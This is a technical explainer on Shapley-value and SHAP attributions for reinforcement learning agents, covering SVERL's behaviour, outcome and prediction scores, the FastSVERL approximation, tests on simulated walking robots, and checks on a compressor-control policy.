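Suppose a developer attributes the value of going north in state 1 to the coordinates $x$ and $y$. The agent visits the four states equally often, so if neither coordinate is known, the prediction is the average value across the states, 8.5. If only $y = 1$ is known, the agent could be in state 1 or 2, which are both worth 8, so the prediction is 8. If only $x = 1$ is known, the agent could be in state 1 or 3, and the prediction is their average value, 8.5.

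| Known features | Predicted return | Actual return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 8 |
| $x$ | 8.5 | 8 |
| $y$ | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 8 | 8 |

If $y$ comes first, it changes the prediction from 8.5 to 8, a marginal gain of −0.5. If it comes after $x$, the prediction again goes from 8.5 to 8. The Shapley value is the average of the two gains:

$$\phi_y = \tfrac12(8 - 8.5) + \tfrac12(8 - 8.5) = -0.5$$

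The score for $x$ is zero. A developer who took these scores as a measure of performance would conclude that the agent relies on $y$ and that observing $y$ makes it perform worse.

The agent doesn't need $y$. When both coordinates are missing, the averaged policy still goes north with probability 1, because the original policy goes north in every state the agent could be in. The agent collects 8 from state 1 whichever coordinates it sees, so both outcome scores are zero. The behaviour scores are also zero, because the probability of going north is always 1. The −0.5 only reflects that the bottom row is further from the goal than the average state.

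This matters for a DQN, whose network outputs only value estimates. In this grid, going east is worth 1 less than going north in every state, so $y$ also gets −0.5 for the value of going east. Because $y$ lowers both estimates equally, it doesn't affect the choice between them. A developer who wants to know why a DQN preferred one action can instead attribute the difference between the two Q-values. Here that difference is always 1, so every feature's score is zero.

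### A forced block and a road sign

In the gridworld, a feature gets a score that isn't warranted as an explanation of performance. Noughts and crosses shows the opposite error. The agent plays X, both players play perfectly, and the reward is −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Every game is a draw, so the correct value estimate is 0 in every position.

In the position that Beechey and colleagues chose, the opponent has two noughts in a line and the agent must mark the bottom-centre square or lose. Each of the nine squares is a feature. All nine score zero when the value estimate is attributed, because the estimate is 0 whichever squares are known. The outcome scores are highest for the two squares holding the opponent's noughts. When those squares are hidden, the agent acts as it would on average across all the positions that match the rest of the board. The best move in some of those positions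 is elsewhere, so the agent sometimes fails to block and loses.

This example is unusually clean because the agent plays perfectly. If it lost some games, its value estimates would vary and the squares would probably get nonzero scores. Beechey and colleagues acknowledge that constant policies and constant value functions are uncommon. They also compared the two kinds of score in all 80 states of a randomly built gridworld and found that the scores differed there too.

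The road sign example distinguishes all three targets. In the 2023 version, a car reaches a junction where the left and right routes are equally short. Its policy is to turn left if it sees a sign and right otherwise, so the sign determines the turn but doesn't affect the length of the route.

The 2025 version illustrates this numerically. The car from the earlier fill-in example now passes two junctions, and its features are again direction and distance. The first sign points right with 10 miles to go, and either turn leads to an equally short route. The second points left with 2 miles to go, and a wrong turn takes the car off the map and ends the episode. Each action gives a reward of -1 and arriving adds 10, so the returns from the two junctions are 8 and 9. The behaviour scores are for the turn the car takes.

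| Target | First junction: direction | First junction: distance | Second junction: direction | Second junction: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Prediction | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At the second junction, a car that can't read the sign turns left half the time, so it collects either 9 or −1, for an average of 4. The sign is therefore worth 5, which the two features share because either one is enough to identify the junction. The prediction scores are negative at the first junction because the return from there, 8, is below the average of 8.5. The arrow is assigned half of this shortfall because it happens to appear only when the car is far from its destination, although an arrow pointing right has nothing to do with distance.

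### Useful information with a negative score

A clue can help the agent while lowering its value estimate. Beechey and colleagues show this with a small version of Mastermind, where the agent has three guesses to find a two-letter code made of As and Bs, and each wrong guess carries a penalty of 1. The agent first guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place, which leaves AB and BA. The clue gets large positive scores for behaviour and outcome because it shows which codes are still worth trying. Its prediction score is strongly negative because, if no letter had been right, the code would have been BB and the agent would have been certain to win on its next guess.

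Outcome scores can also be negative, and for a different reason. In one of the 2025 examples, a missing square in a grid blocks the way north from state 1, so the agent has to go east into state 2. It goes north in every other state it visits. In state 2, knowing only that it is in the bottom row makes the agent more likely to go east, because east is the right move in state 1. This lowers the return from 6.83 with no information to 6.5. Knowing $x$ alone is enough for the full return of 7. The resulting scores are about +0.33 for $x$ and −0.17 for $y$. The negative score means that $y$ is misleading when $x$ is missing. It doesn't mean that the agent would do better without its $y$ reading, since it already gets 7 with both coordinates.

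### Choosing a target while debugging

When a single action looks odd, behaviour scores are the right ones to compute, preferably for both that action and the one the developer expected, because scores for one action can be incomplete. In one state of another 2023 grid, $x$ contributes more than $y$ to the probability of the best move, north, but the two contribute equally to the return because $x$ also raises the probability of the worst move, east.

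When the return drops, the developer needs outcome scores, because behaviour scores would also pick out features like the first road sign, which change what the agent does without lowering the return. The framework can calculate outcome scores locally, by withholding features in a single state, as above, or globally, by withholding them in every state, which is closer to a permanent sensor failure. Both versions show which features the return depends on, but to find the cause of the drop, the developer still has to check whether one of those features has gone wrong.

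However, a policy could develop a fault without its return changing. For example, a delivery robot could start braking too hard. *BXRL* (2026) proposes replacing the expected return in SVERL with a chosen measure of behaviour, which would let the developer attribute the hard braking directly.

Prediction scores are for diagnosing wrong value estimates, such as those of the Seaquest agent, which did not rise when a diver was within reach. As a constructed example, suppose the network in the first gridworld estimates 10 for state 1 instead of 8 and is right about the other three states. The scores in state 1 become +0.75 for $x$ and +0.25 for $y$. The true value doesn't depend on $x$, so any nonzero score for $x$ indicates a mistake in the network. If the agent still goes north, its behaviour and outcome scores stay at zero and don't show the problem. Prediction scores alone can't show that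 an estimate is wrong, so the developer first has to compare the estimates with the returns that the agent actually collects.

The choice of target also affects a feature's average score over many states. As with the linear traffic controller, each feature's behaviour and prediction scores average to exactly zero over the states the policy visits, because the average of a conditional average is the overall average. Outcome scores don't have to average to zero, because their baseline is the return of an agent acting without information rather than an average over states.

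Whichever target the developer picks, they can easily invent a reason for a score. The 2023 paper examined a taxi on its way to a passenger and reported that the taxi's $y$ coordinate contributed much more to the return than $x$. The paper's explanation was that without $y$, the agent was more likely to attempt a pick-up in the wrong place, which carries a penalty of 10. In 2025, Beechey and colleagues reported that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates. In the corrected scores, $x$ contributes more than $y$. The original explanation had sounded convincing because it described only some of the coalitions that a Shapley value averages over.

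Beechey and colleagues were more careful with a puzzling result in Minesweeper. The agent plays on a 4 × 4 board with two mines, and in one position the unopened squares hiding the mines had negative outcome scores. A possible reason is that seeing a square unopened makes the agent more likely to open it. They tested this by computing behaviour scores for opening each square. For every unopened square, seeing it unopened raised the probability that the agent would open it, which supports the explanation.

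### Learning the scores instead of computing them

That Minesweeper board has 16 features and about 175,000 states, which is close to the limit for exact calculation. The amount of computation depends on the number of states as well as the number of coalitions, because each payoff is an average over the state space. Explaining outcomes takes even more computation, because every combination of a state and a coalition defines a different modified policy, and the return of each policy has to be estimated. A Mastermind game with 8 features and 53 states has 13,568 such combinations, and one with 15 features and 100,000 states has more than 3 billion.

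*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* introduces a method called FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to predict these quantities. For behaviour it uses two. The characteristic model receives a state in which a placeholder replaces the unknown features, and learns to reproduce the policy's output by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\pi(s,a) - \hat\pi(s,a \mid K)\bigr|^2$$

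The model can't distinguish states that share the same known features, so it minimises its error by predicting the average target across them, which is exactly the conditional payoff. A placeholder works here because the model, unlike the policy, was trained on inputs that contain it.

The Shapley model then predicts the scores of all the features at once. Its training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Bigl|v(K) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in K} \hat\phi_i\Bigr|^2$$

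so that the scores of the features in a coalition add up, as nearly as possible, to what that coalition contributes. The training samples coalitions with weights chosen to make the Shapley values the best solution. A final correction spreads any remaining difference equally over the features so that the total is right.

To explain outcomes, FastSVERL adds a value network that takes the current state, the state to be explained and the coalition as inputs, so one network can estimate the returns of all the modified policies.

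The paper compared the results with exact values in a gridworld with 7 states and in two Mastermind games, one with 53 states and one with more than 100,000, although exact outcome scores were infeasible to compute in the larger game. The models converged to low errors, and in the 53-state game the mean squared error for the outcome scores and the two kinds of payoff behind them fell below 0.01. That bound is fairly loose for action probabilities, since a mean squared error of 0.01 means scores are typically off by 0.1. Shapley models trained on approximate payoffs were also less accurate than those trained on exact ones.

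On grids of up to several dimensions, the number of training updates grew roughly polynomially with the number of states and depended little on the number of features. In the largest Mastermind game, with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, the behaviour models converged after about 1.2 million and 0.7 million updates, similar to the two next-largest games. This shows training is stable, but nobody can compute the true scores for this game to check the models' estimates.

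The paper presents one explanation from that game as a sanity check. The code has four letters, each A, B or C. The agent has guessed AACA, CCCC, CBCC and BCCC, and now guesses CCCB. Its second, third and fourth guesses have the largest scores and the first has a neutral one, which the paper describes as logical because the first guess is redundant by now. But the clues from the later three guesses leave two possible codes, CCCB and CCBC. Only the first guess, which had one letter in the right place and none in the wrong place, rules out CCBC. The scores alone don't show whether the neutral score is an approximation error or a result of conditional fill-in. Conditional fill-in could produce it because an agent that had received a different first clue would have made different guesses later, so the later guesses partly reveal that clue.

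A faster variant omits the characteristic model. Whenever training requires a payoff, it uses the policy's output at one recorded state that matches the known features. These values are noisy but correct on average. For behaviour scores in the 53-state game, this variant halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact payoffs. It saved little time for outcomes, where estimating returns takes most of the computation.

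Developers often want to inspect a policy while it is still learning, and FastSVERL can update its networks alongside the agent. With only one or two updates for each policy update, however, the error in the prediction scores rose sharply as the agent's return was improving fastest. The error stayed fairly low with ten or fifty updates. A sudden change in the scores during training may therefore mean only that the explanation is lagging behind the policy.

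### What it means to hide a feature

Every outcome score depends on a hypothetical agent that is missing part of its input. Beechey and colleagues justify using an averaged policy for this agent by proving that it is the closest to the original, in mean squared error, of all policies that see only the known features. The averaged policy is therefore a good imitation of the original, but it doesn't predict what the network would do if a sensor failed.

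The imitation can behave strangely because it has no memory. In the grid with the missing square, the agent in state 1 has an expected return of 6 with full information. Without its coordinates, it tries to go north into the blocked square six times out of seven. Each time, it stays where it is, loses 1 from its return, and draws again with the same odds, so its expected return is 0. An agent with a memory would try another direction after the first few failures. The scores of 4 for $x$ and 2 for $y$ in that state therefore partly reflect the imitation's lack of memory. Experiments, such as those that hide features from simulated walking robots, can test whether such scores match what a trained policy loses.

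Marginal fill-in would give a different imitation, but it can be manipulated. According to *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, someone could get almost any explanation they liked by changing a model only on inputs that never occur, which leaves its normal behaviour intact. Conditional fill-in prevents this because it uses only states that the policy visits.

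Another option is to train the agent with missing features from the start, so that it learns how to act without them. Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022), in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, did this for Connect Four by randomly hiding the colours of pieces during training. Beechey and colleagues object that this work limited how many features could be missing at once, even though a Shapley value needs every coalition and some features matter only when many others are missing. Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSURE*, use a single network that both chooses actions and handles missing features. They report more accurate explanations of expected return in noughts and crosses and Minesweeper, and they can also attribute the agent's uncertainty about that return. Training with missing features seems to define them in a way that better reflects the agent's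 behaviour, but it can't explain a policy that has already been trained without them.

The evidence for the framework comes almost entirely from small puzzles and grids with discrete features, where the authors could often work out the right answer in advance. They have not tested whether the scores help people understand or repair an agent. Even cart-pole, which has only four features, would be a new kind of test, because those features are continuous and recorded states rarely match exactly.

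## Simulated walking robots: whether attributions predict what a policy needs

A SHAP score can show how much a feature changed a policy's action. Developers often have other questions, such as whether a robot could manage without one of its sensors. In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024) tested whether SHAP scores predict this. They computed SHAP values for policies that control simulated machines, then hid one feature at a time and measured the resulting return.

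Five of the six tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and reward a robot for moving quickly in one direction. Swimmer is a jointed chain with two rotors, Hopper has one leg, Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two, and Ant has four. The sixth task is a version of LunarLander with continuous engine controls. The agents observe 8 to 27 features, mostly positions, angles and speeds, and output 2 to 8 numbers at every step, which for the robots are joint torques. SHAP can explain these actions directly because torques, unlike traffic phases, can be meaningfully averaged.

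### How KernelSHAP estimates the scores

Ant's 27 features form about 134 million coalitions, far too many to evaluate for each state. KernelSHAP evaluates a sample of them and estimates all the scores together:

1. Choose a state and one output of the policy, such as the torque at one joint.
2. Sample some coalitions. Write each one as a list $z$ of zeros and ones, where $z_j = 1$ means that feature $j$ is known.
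3. For each coalition, keep the current values of the known features and take the others from the background data. Run the policy on the resulting inputs and average its outputs.
4. Fit a linear model to these averages, using weighted least squares:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{J} \phi_j z_j$$

5. Read off the coefficients. The constant $\phi_0$ is the average output over the background data, and $\phi_j$ is the SHAP value of feature $j$.

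The weights in step 4 make the coefficients equal the Shapley values once the sample includes every coalition. Lundberg and Lee proved that the right weight for a coalition of $|z|$ features out of $J$ is

$$w(z) = \frac{J-1}{\binom{J}{|z|}\,|z|\,(J-|z|)}$$

With Swimmer's 8 features, a coalition of one feature has a weight of 0.125 and a coalition of four has a weight of 0.00625. Very small and very large coalitions get the most weight because they isolate single features. A coalition of one shows what a feature does alone, and a coalition of seven shows what changes when only one feature is missing. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, which forces the model to match them exactly, as the efficiency axiom requires.

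The threshold policy from the cart-pole section provides a quick check. Its average output was 0.5 with nothing known, 0.5 with only the angle known, and 0 with only the angular velocity known or with both. The two scores must add up to −0.5, and the two one-feature coalitions have equal weight, so the regression minimises

$$(0.5 - 0.5 - \phi_\theta)^2 + (0 - 0.5 - \phi_{\dot\theta})^2$$

The best fit is 0 for the angle and −0.5 for angular velocity, the same as the marginal scores calculated earlier.

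A policy with several outputs needs a separate set of scores for each one. Ant has 8 outputs, so every state produces 216 scores.

### How much background data to use

Computing time rises with the number of background states because step 3 runs the policy on more inputs. For larger problems, the SHAP documentation suggests using a single reference value or summarising the data with k-means, which groups similar states into a chosen number of clusters and returns the centre of each.

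Engelhardt and colleagues recorded ten episodes of each task, which gave about 10,000 states per robot and 1,700 for the lander. They reduced these to between 1 and 100 background states, either by random sampling or by clustering, and explained the same 1,000 states each time. They measured error as the root mean squared difference between the resulting scores and those from 1,000 background states, in units of each action's standard deviation.

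With random sampling, each halving of the error took about four times as many background states. Clustering mostly gave smaller errors. For Hopper, the fitted curves give an error of 0.22 with 5 random states and 0.12 with 5 cluster centres, falling to about 0.05 and 0.01 with 100 of each. On Ant, clustering roughly halved the error but didn't make it fall any faster as states were added. Clustering took tens of seconds at most, while the SHAP calculation took hours on the larger robots.

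On all six tasks, five background states were enough to bring the error well below the natural spread of the SHAP values. This shows that the scores are stable, but not that they are correct, because the reference scores came from the same method with more data. Marginal fill-in can create unrealistic inputs, such as a knee angle from mid-stride combined with a foot speed from a landing. A larger background only gives a more precise average over such inputs. Clustering can also add unrealistic states, since the average of a left step and a right step may have both legs together.

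Changing the type of fill-in can alter a ranking that looks stable. *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (2021) compared KernelSHAP on a robot arm with causal SHAP, which accounts for an assumed order of cause and effect among the features. KernelSHAP gave higher scores to the distances between the gripper and the lever's base, while causal SHAP gave higher scores to the joint angles that determine those distances, a disagreement that more background data wouldn't settle.

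An exact ranking of features also needs more background data than a rough one. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) explained a network that predicts deaths in intensive care, using 100 random background sets of each size. Pairs of rankings scored 0.43 on average with 100 background patients and 0.64 with 1,000 on a measure of exact order, where 1 means the rankings are identical. The scores were 0.87 and 0.92 on a looser measure of whether features stay in the same quarter of the ranking. The middle of the ranking was the least stable. Yuan and colleagues recommend using as much background data as is practical.

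This advice is compatible with the robot results. Engelhardt and colleagues measured the size of the errors, and even a tiny error can swap the ranks of two features with similar scores. A small background dataset is enough to separate the strongest features from the weakest, but not to show that the sixth-ranked feature matters more than the seventh.

### Hiding one feature at a time

To get one importance score per feature, Engelhardt and colleagues averaged the absolute SHAP values over $N = 1000$ states and then over the $A$ action dimensions:

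$$FI_j = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{a=1}^{A} \frac{1}{\sigma_a}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\phi_{j,a}^{(n)}\bigr|\right)$$

Dividing by $\sigma_a$, the standard deviation of action $a$, stops outputs with a large range from dominating. But averaging over actions can hide differences between them. In Swimmer, for example, the sideways velocity of the front tip strongly affects one rotor but barely affects the other.

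They then replaced one feature with its average value and ran the same policy for 100 episodes without retraining it. The table gives the correlation between a feature's importance and the return when that feature is hidden. The correlation should be negative, because hiding an important feature should lower the return.

| Task | Features | Action dimensions | Return with all features | Correlation |
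|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | 354 | −0.909 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 2 | 279 | −0.829 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 4,470 | −0.687 |
| Ant | 27 | 8 | 5,967 | −0.557 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 12,098 | −0.530 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 3,660 | −0.036 |

Importance accounts for 83% of the variation in return for Swimmer but only 28% for HalfCheetah, based on the squared correlations. The correlations are also imprecise, since each is calculated from only as many data points as the agent has features. For LunarLander, a standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.30 to −0.97.

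SHAP importance measures how much a feature typically changes the action, whereas the return lost when that feature is hidden depends on the consequences of the resulting wrong actions. Engelhardt and colleagues watched episodes in which hiding a low-scoring feature caused a large loss. In every case, the episode ended because the robot fell over or reached a position that the simulator classifies as unhealthy. A feature can have little effect on the torques for most of an episode and still be needed to keep the robot upright.

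The paper suggests that the scores may be less reliable for unstable robots such as Hopper than for Swimmer, which can't fall. That seems plausible, but LunarLander doesn't fit the pattern well, because it has the second-strongest correlation even though it can crash.

Fixing the torso angle while the torso's angular velocity keeps changing also gives the policy contradictory readings. Some of the lost return may therefore come from the policy's response to inputs that never occurred in training, rather than from the missing information.

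An average return can also hide two very different outcomes. When the agent could not observe the angle of the front tip, Swimmer's episodes went either very well or very badly. The robot moves forward only if the rear rotor swings to the side opposite the tip. The agent could still observe the tip's angular velocity, but this is zero at both ends of the swing, so it doesn't indicate which side the tip is on. The return was good when the agent swung the rotor to the correct side, and the robot came to a standstill when it chose the wrong one. The mean lies between these two groups, and few episodes had a return close to it.

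### What Hopper's policy needs and what the task needs

Hopper lost most of its return whichever feature the researchers hid. The correlation is close to zero because the returns were all similarly low, leaving almost no differences for the importance scores to predict.

To test whether hopping requires all 11 features, Engelhardt and colleagues trained new agents, each with one feature fixed at zero from the start. None matched the original agent, but all reached a return of around 3,000 or more except those trained without the torso angle, the thigh angle or the foot's angular velocity. The original policy therefore depended on several features that a new policy can largely do without.

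Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, provide a partial check on this result. They didn't compute SHAP values, but they trained agents with missing features on four of the same robots, using a different algorithm, SAC. The table shows some of their average best returns. The last column is for agents with a recurrent network, which can remember earlier observations.

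| Robot and return with all features | Missing features | Return | Return with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 3,500 | Torso angle | 2,073 | 562 |
| Hopper, 3,500 | Thigh angle | 1,450 | 2,432 |
| Hopper, 3,500 | Forward velocity | 3,321 | 2,878 |
| Hopper, 3,500 | Forward and vertical velocity | 655 | 1,978 |
| Hopper, 3,500 | All four angular velocities | 372 | 3,468 |
| HalfCheetah, 12,400 | Forward velocity | 896 | 7,939 |
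| Walker2d, 4,050 | Forward velocity | 3,640 | 1,105 |
| Ant, 4,000 | Forward velocity | 3,084 | 994 |

Of the five features that Juliani and colleagues removed one at a time, the torso and thigh angles again reduced Hopper's return the most when removed. But results for one robot may not apply to another. Forward velocity directly affects the reward of all four robots, yet Hopper lost only about 5% of its return without it, while HalfCheetah lost 93%.

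### Features that are harmless to remove singly

Engelhardt and colleagues warn against removing features one after another on the basis of single-feature tests. Hiding several features together often caused a complete breakdown, even when hiding each one alone had little effect.

The same problem occurs with Hopper's velocities in retrained agents. Removing the forward velocity lowered the return only slightly, but removing both velocities cut it to 655. Juliani and colleagues didn't remove the vertical velocity alone, but Engelhardt and colleagues did, and their retrained agent still reached around 3,000. This is probably because a hopping gait links the two velocities, so either one gives the policy some information about the other.

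Removing inputs one at a time misses this. Suppose a robot has two tilt sensors and earns a return of 3,000 if at least one works but only 200 if neither does. Removing either sensor alone doesn't change the return, so both look unnecessary. A Shapley value of the return, the kind of outcome score described in the previous section, would give each sensor 1,400, because it also counts what a sensor adds when the other is missing. Engelhardt and colleagues left this approach for future work because of the computation it requires. *BXRL* puts the limit for exact calculation at about 20 features, which would rule it out for Ant.

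Memory can sometimes replace a missing sensor. On Hopper, the recurrent agent scored 3,468 without any angular velocities, probably because it could infer them from successive angles. But on Walker2d and Ant, the recurrent agents did far worse than the non-recurrent ones.

### When a ranking helps to choose sensors

Developers have also used attributions to choose a smaller set of features and then trained a policy that worked well with it. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, used integrated gradients to rank groups of sensors on a simulated four-legged robot. This method adds up a feature's gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one. Policies trained with only the key sensors performed about as well as those trained with all of them. Ranking groups probably helped, because sensors in the same group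 can often replace each other.

Khan, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI-aided Feature Selection and Model Reduction for DRL-based V2X Resource Allocation*, did something similar for agents that assign radio channels and transmission power to vehicles. They ranked the features by SHAP importance and masked them cumulatively, starting with the least important. When the average reward changed by more than a set threshold, they stopped, put back the last feature and retrained the agents once. The new agents used 19 of the original 24 features and reached about 97% of the original training performance.

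This procedure tests the features as a set, unlike removing them one at a time. But Khan and colleagues didn't compare it with removing five features at random, so it is unclear how much the ranking contributed. They also measured the effect of masking on recorded states. That could miss the main danger for a walking robot, where one wrong torque changes every state that follows.

Attributions can also guide training. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses SHAP scores to weight features while the agent learns. On BipedalWalker, another simulated two-legged robot, the method outperformed every comparison method at all noise levels tested. It worked with both marginal and conditional fill-in, so a score may help filter out noise even when its exact value depends on the fill-in.

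### A jump in a SHAP curve

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*, Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering drew an attribution trace like the one in the cart-pole debugging session, but for a simulated car. They plotted each input against the distance travelled and coloured it by its SHAP value. This kind of plot works well with a single action but becomes hard to read for a robot with many joints.

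Engelhardt and colleagues plotted attribution scores over about 70 steps of Swimmer. For the first rotor, the score of the tip's sideways velocity was high and positive until about step 10, then dropped steeply, became strongly negative, and rose again around step 25. These changes reflect jumps in the rotor's action at the same moments, though a developer could mistake them for a change in how the policy uses the velocity. The scores must add up to the action minus its average, so when the action changes sign, the scores of the features that contribute most to it usually change sign too.

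For example, suppose a linear policy sets the torque to twice the velocity, and both average zero. When the velocity goes from 0.4 to −0.4, its SHAP value goes from 0.8 to −0.8, even though the policy's rule hasn't changed. The negative SHAP value means that the velocity now pushes the torque in the other direction, not that it has become harmful.

The action therefore belongs on the same plot as the SHAP values. If one feature's SHAP value jumps while the action stays steady, at least one other feature's SHAP value must have moved the opposite way, which is worth investigating. Plotting a feature's SHAP values against the feature's values is also useful. If the points from before and after a jump lie on the same curve, there is no sign that the policy has changed how it uses the feature.

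### Deciding which sensor to drop

The right test depends on why the sensor might be missing. If it could fail while the robot is running, the developer should test the existing policy with the readings a broken sensor would produce, such as zero or the last value before the fault. The Hopper test used an average value, which may not resemble any real fault. If the aim is to build a cheaper robot without the sensor, the developer should train several new policies without it, because results can vary widely between training runs. The five runs for Hopper without its torso angle had a mean of 2,073 and a standard deviation of 1,424.

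In a fast simulator, the developer may not need SHAP to find which single features the policy depends on. Hiding each of Ant's 27 features for 100 episodes takes 2,700 episodes and directly measures how much performance drops. Testing every pair would take another 35,100 episodes, and testing larger sets quickly becomes impractical. A SHAP ranking is more useful for choosing which sets to try first. It is also useful when hiding a sensor would be dangerous, as on a real robot, although a low score is then weak evidence that the sensor is unnecessary.

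A clustered background of 50 to 100 states is a reasonable starting point for the ranking. The developer can repeat the calculation with a different background and treat features that swap places as tied. Scoring each joint separately will show whether a feature with a low average score is vital to one joint.

Before removing any sensors, the developer should test the policy without the whole set at once and look at individual episodes as well as the mean return. A few falls in 100 episodes may barely change the mean but still be unacceptable on a real robot. A useful comparison is to remove the same number of sensors at random. If the policy does equally well without those, the SHAP ranking didn't help with the choice.

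## A factory compressor controller: checking that a policy makes physical sense

Engelhardt and colleagues tested SHAP rankings by hiding a robot's sensors one at a time and measuring how much return the policy lost. Engineers often use a quicker test, checking whether the ranking agrees with what they know about the machine. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, applied this test to a policy that runs air compressors. They concluded that the policy was physically plausible and that this supports using it in a real plant.

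### The plant and its reward

The plant supplies compressed air to a tool factory. It has one fixed-speed compressor, which is either on or off, and two variable-speed ones, each rated at 30 kW. They feed tanks and pipes that hold about 5 cubic metres. The pressure must stay below 8 bar, and compressing air further than the factory needs wastes electricity.

The agent trained with PPO in a simulator that updates the pressure $p$ at every step:

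$$p_{\text{next}} = p\left(1 + \frac{\Delta V}{V}\right)$$

Here $\Delta V$ is the air the compressors add during the step minus the air the factory uses, and $V$ is the total storage volume. At 8 bar, a shortfall of 0.05 cubic metres in one step lowers the pressure by 0.08 bar. The agent observes the pressure, a forecast of demand for the next few five-second steps, and the current load of each compressor. It then chooses a setpoint for every compressor. Bezold and colleagues name each set-up by its number of compressors and forecast steps, so 3C3F has three of each and 1C1F has one of each.

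The reward is $-(C_{\text{energy}} + P_{\text{pressure}} + P_{\text{switching}})$. The switching penalty applies when a fixed-speed compressor turns on and off more often than its manufacturer allows. The pressure penalty is

$$P_{\text{pressure}} = \alpha \cdot \max\left(0,\ \frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}} - 1\right)$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the target pressure and $\alpha$ is a weight. This penalty is zero whenever the pressure is at or below the target. An agent that never switched on a compressor would therefore pay nothing, even if the factory ran out of air. The trained agent does supply air, so something in the training must have discouraged this, but the published reward doesn't show what.

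On one representative day of recorded demand, the policy kept the pressure under 8 bar and lower than the installed controller did, and it used about 4% less energy. A single day is weak evidence for a saving that small. The agent's forecasts also seem to be the recorded future demand, since the paper leaves forecast uncertainty for later work, and forecasts that accurate might not be available in the factory.

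### What each check can catch

The simplest check is an input sweep. Bezold and colleagues fixed the pressure at 7.9, 8.0, 8.1, 8.2 or 8.3 bar and raised the demand forecast from zero to three times the largest compressor's capacity. At the lower pressures, output rose with demand, smoothly with one compressor and in jumps with three, much as an ordinary controller switches on extra machines when demand crosses a threshold. An engineer would immediately see from these curves if a policy cut its output as demand grew. But only one of the five pressures is below the 8-bar limit, so the sweep barely covers the range where the plant should operate. It also can't show whether the policy depends on any input that is held fixed.

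Gradient saliency covers every input. Averaged over 800 random states, it ranked pressure first in all four set-ups and the first demand forecast second, while the compressor loads scored low. This check could expose a strong dependence on a compressor's load that the sweep had missed. But it uses absolute values, so a policy that raised output when the pressure was too high would get the same score as one that lowered it.

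Mean absolute SHAP values have the same weakness, but the individual SHAP values keep their signs. Plotting each feature's SHAP values against its readings showed that low pressure raised the output and high pressure lowered it, in a nearly straight line, while a high forecast raised the output and a low one lowered it. These plots would reveal a reversed response, which a bar chart of average importance hides. The calculation used 120 test states and 1,024 background states, far more background states than the robot experiments suggest it needs.

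For the 3C3F policy, SHAP gave the load of compressor 1 a higher average score than the first forecast, while saliency ranked the forecast above every compressor load. Bezold and colleagues suggest that features interact more in complex set-ups. A threshold could also produce this disagreement. Suppose the output is $0.2f$, where $f$ is the forecast, plus 0.3 whenever a compressor's load is above 0.5, and both inputs vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

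| Feature | Mean absolute gradient | Mean absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Compressor load | 0 | 0.15 |

The output's derivative with respect to load is zero on both sides of the jump, but crossing the jump changes the output more than the forecast usually does. A neural network would have a steep slope instead of a jump, and the load's saliency score would depend heavily on how many of the 800 states fell on that slope. A sweep of the compressor's load would show whether this explains the disagreement.

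The SHAP calculation is also limited because it explains only the sum of the compressor setpoints. If a high load on compressor 1 made the policy move 0.3 of the output to compressor 2, the contributions of −0.3 and +0.3 would cancel. The low scores for compressor loads may therefore mean only that the loads have little effect on the total supply. The loads could still affect which compressor provides it, and separate scores for each setpoint would show this.

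The policy's memory also complicates all three checks. Its network includes an LSTM, which carries information from one step to the next, although the paper calls the policy Markovian, meaning its action depends only on the current state. A policy with memory can respond differently to the same readings depending on what came before. An isolated test state has no history, and the paper doesn't specify what the LSTM's memory contained during the checks.

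### Nine boundary cases and two sweeps over time

To examine individual decisions, Bezold and colleagues combined the minimum, nominal and maximum pressures with demand forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100%. For each of the nine cases, they drew a waterfall plot, which starts at the average output and adds each feature's SHAP value to reach the actual output. Pressure had a large positive SHAP value at its minimum and a large negative one at its maximum. The forecast's SHAP value was strongly negative at 0% and strongly positive at 100%, while the compressor loads' SHAP values mostly stayed near zero.

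Cases where the two main inputs conflict are the most useful. For example, at maximum pressure with a 100% forecast, the pressure lowers the output and the forecast raises it. The final output then matters more than the sign of each score, because the compressors could still run too hard even if pressure has a large negative score. The engineer can feed that output into the simulator and check whether the pressure exceeds 8 bar.

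The time-resolved sweeps calculate SHAP values at every step of a scripted scenario. One varies demand while the pressure stays constant, and the other varies the pressure in waves while demand stays constant. In the demand sweep, the forecast features dominated as demand rose and had negative scores when demand was low. The script sets the pressure regardless of what the agent does, so the sweeps can't show whether the controller would overshoot or oscillate. The paper calls the scenarios closed-loop, but in a closed loop the agent's actions would change the pressure.

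Pressure had a positive SHAP value throughout the pressure sweep but a strongly negative one in the boundary cases at maximum pressure. The two results are compatible if the sweep stayed below the average pressure in the background data, but the paper doesn't discuss the difference. It calls both results physically plausible, which suggests that a wide range of results could have passed this check.

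### Random states and the states a plant visits

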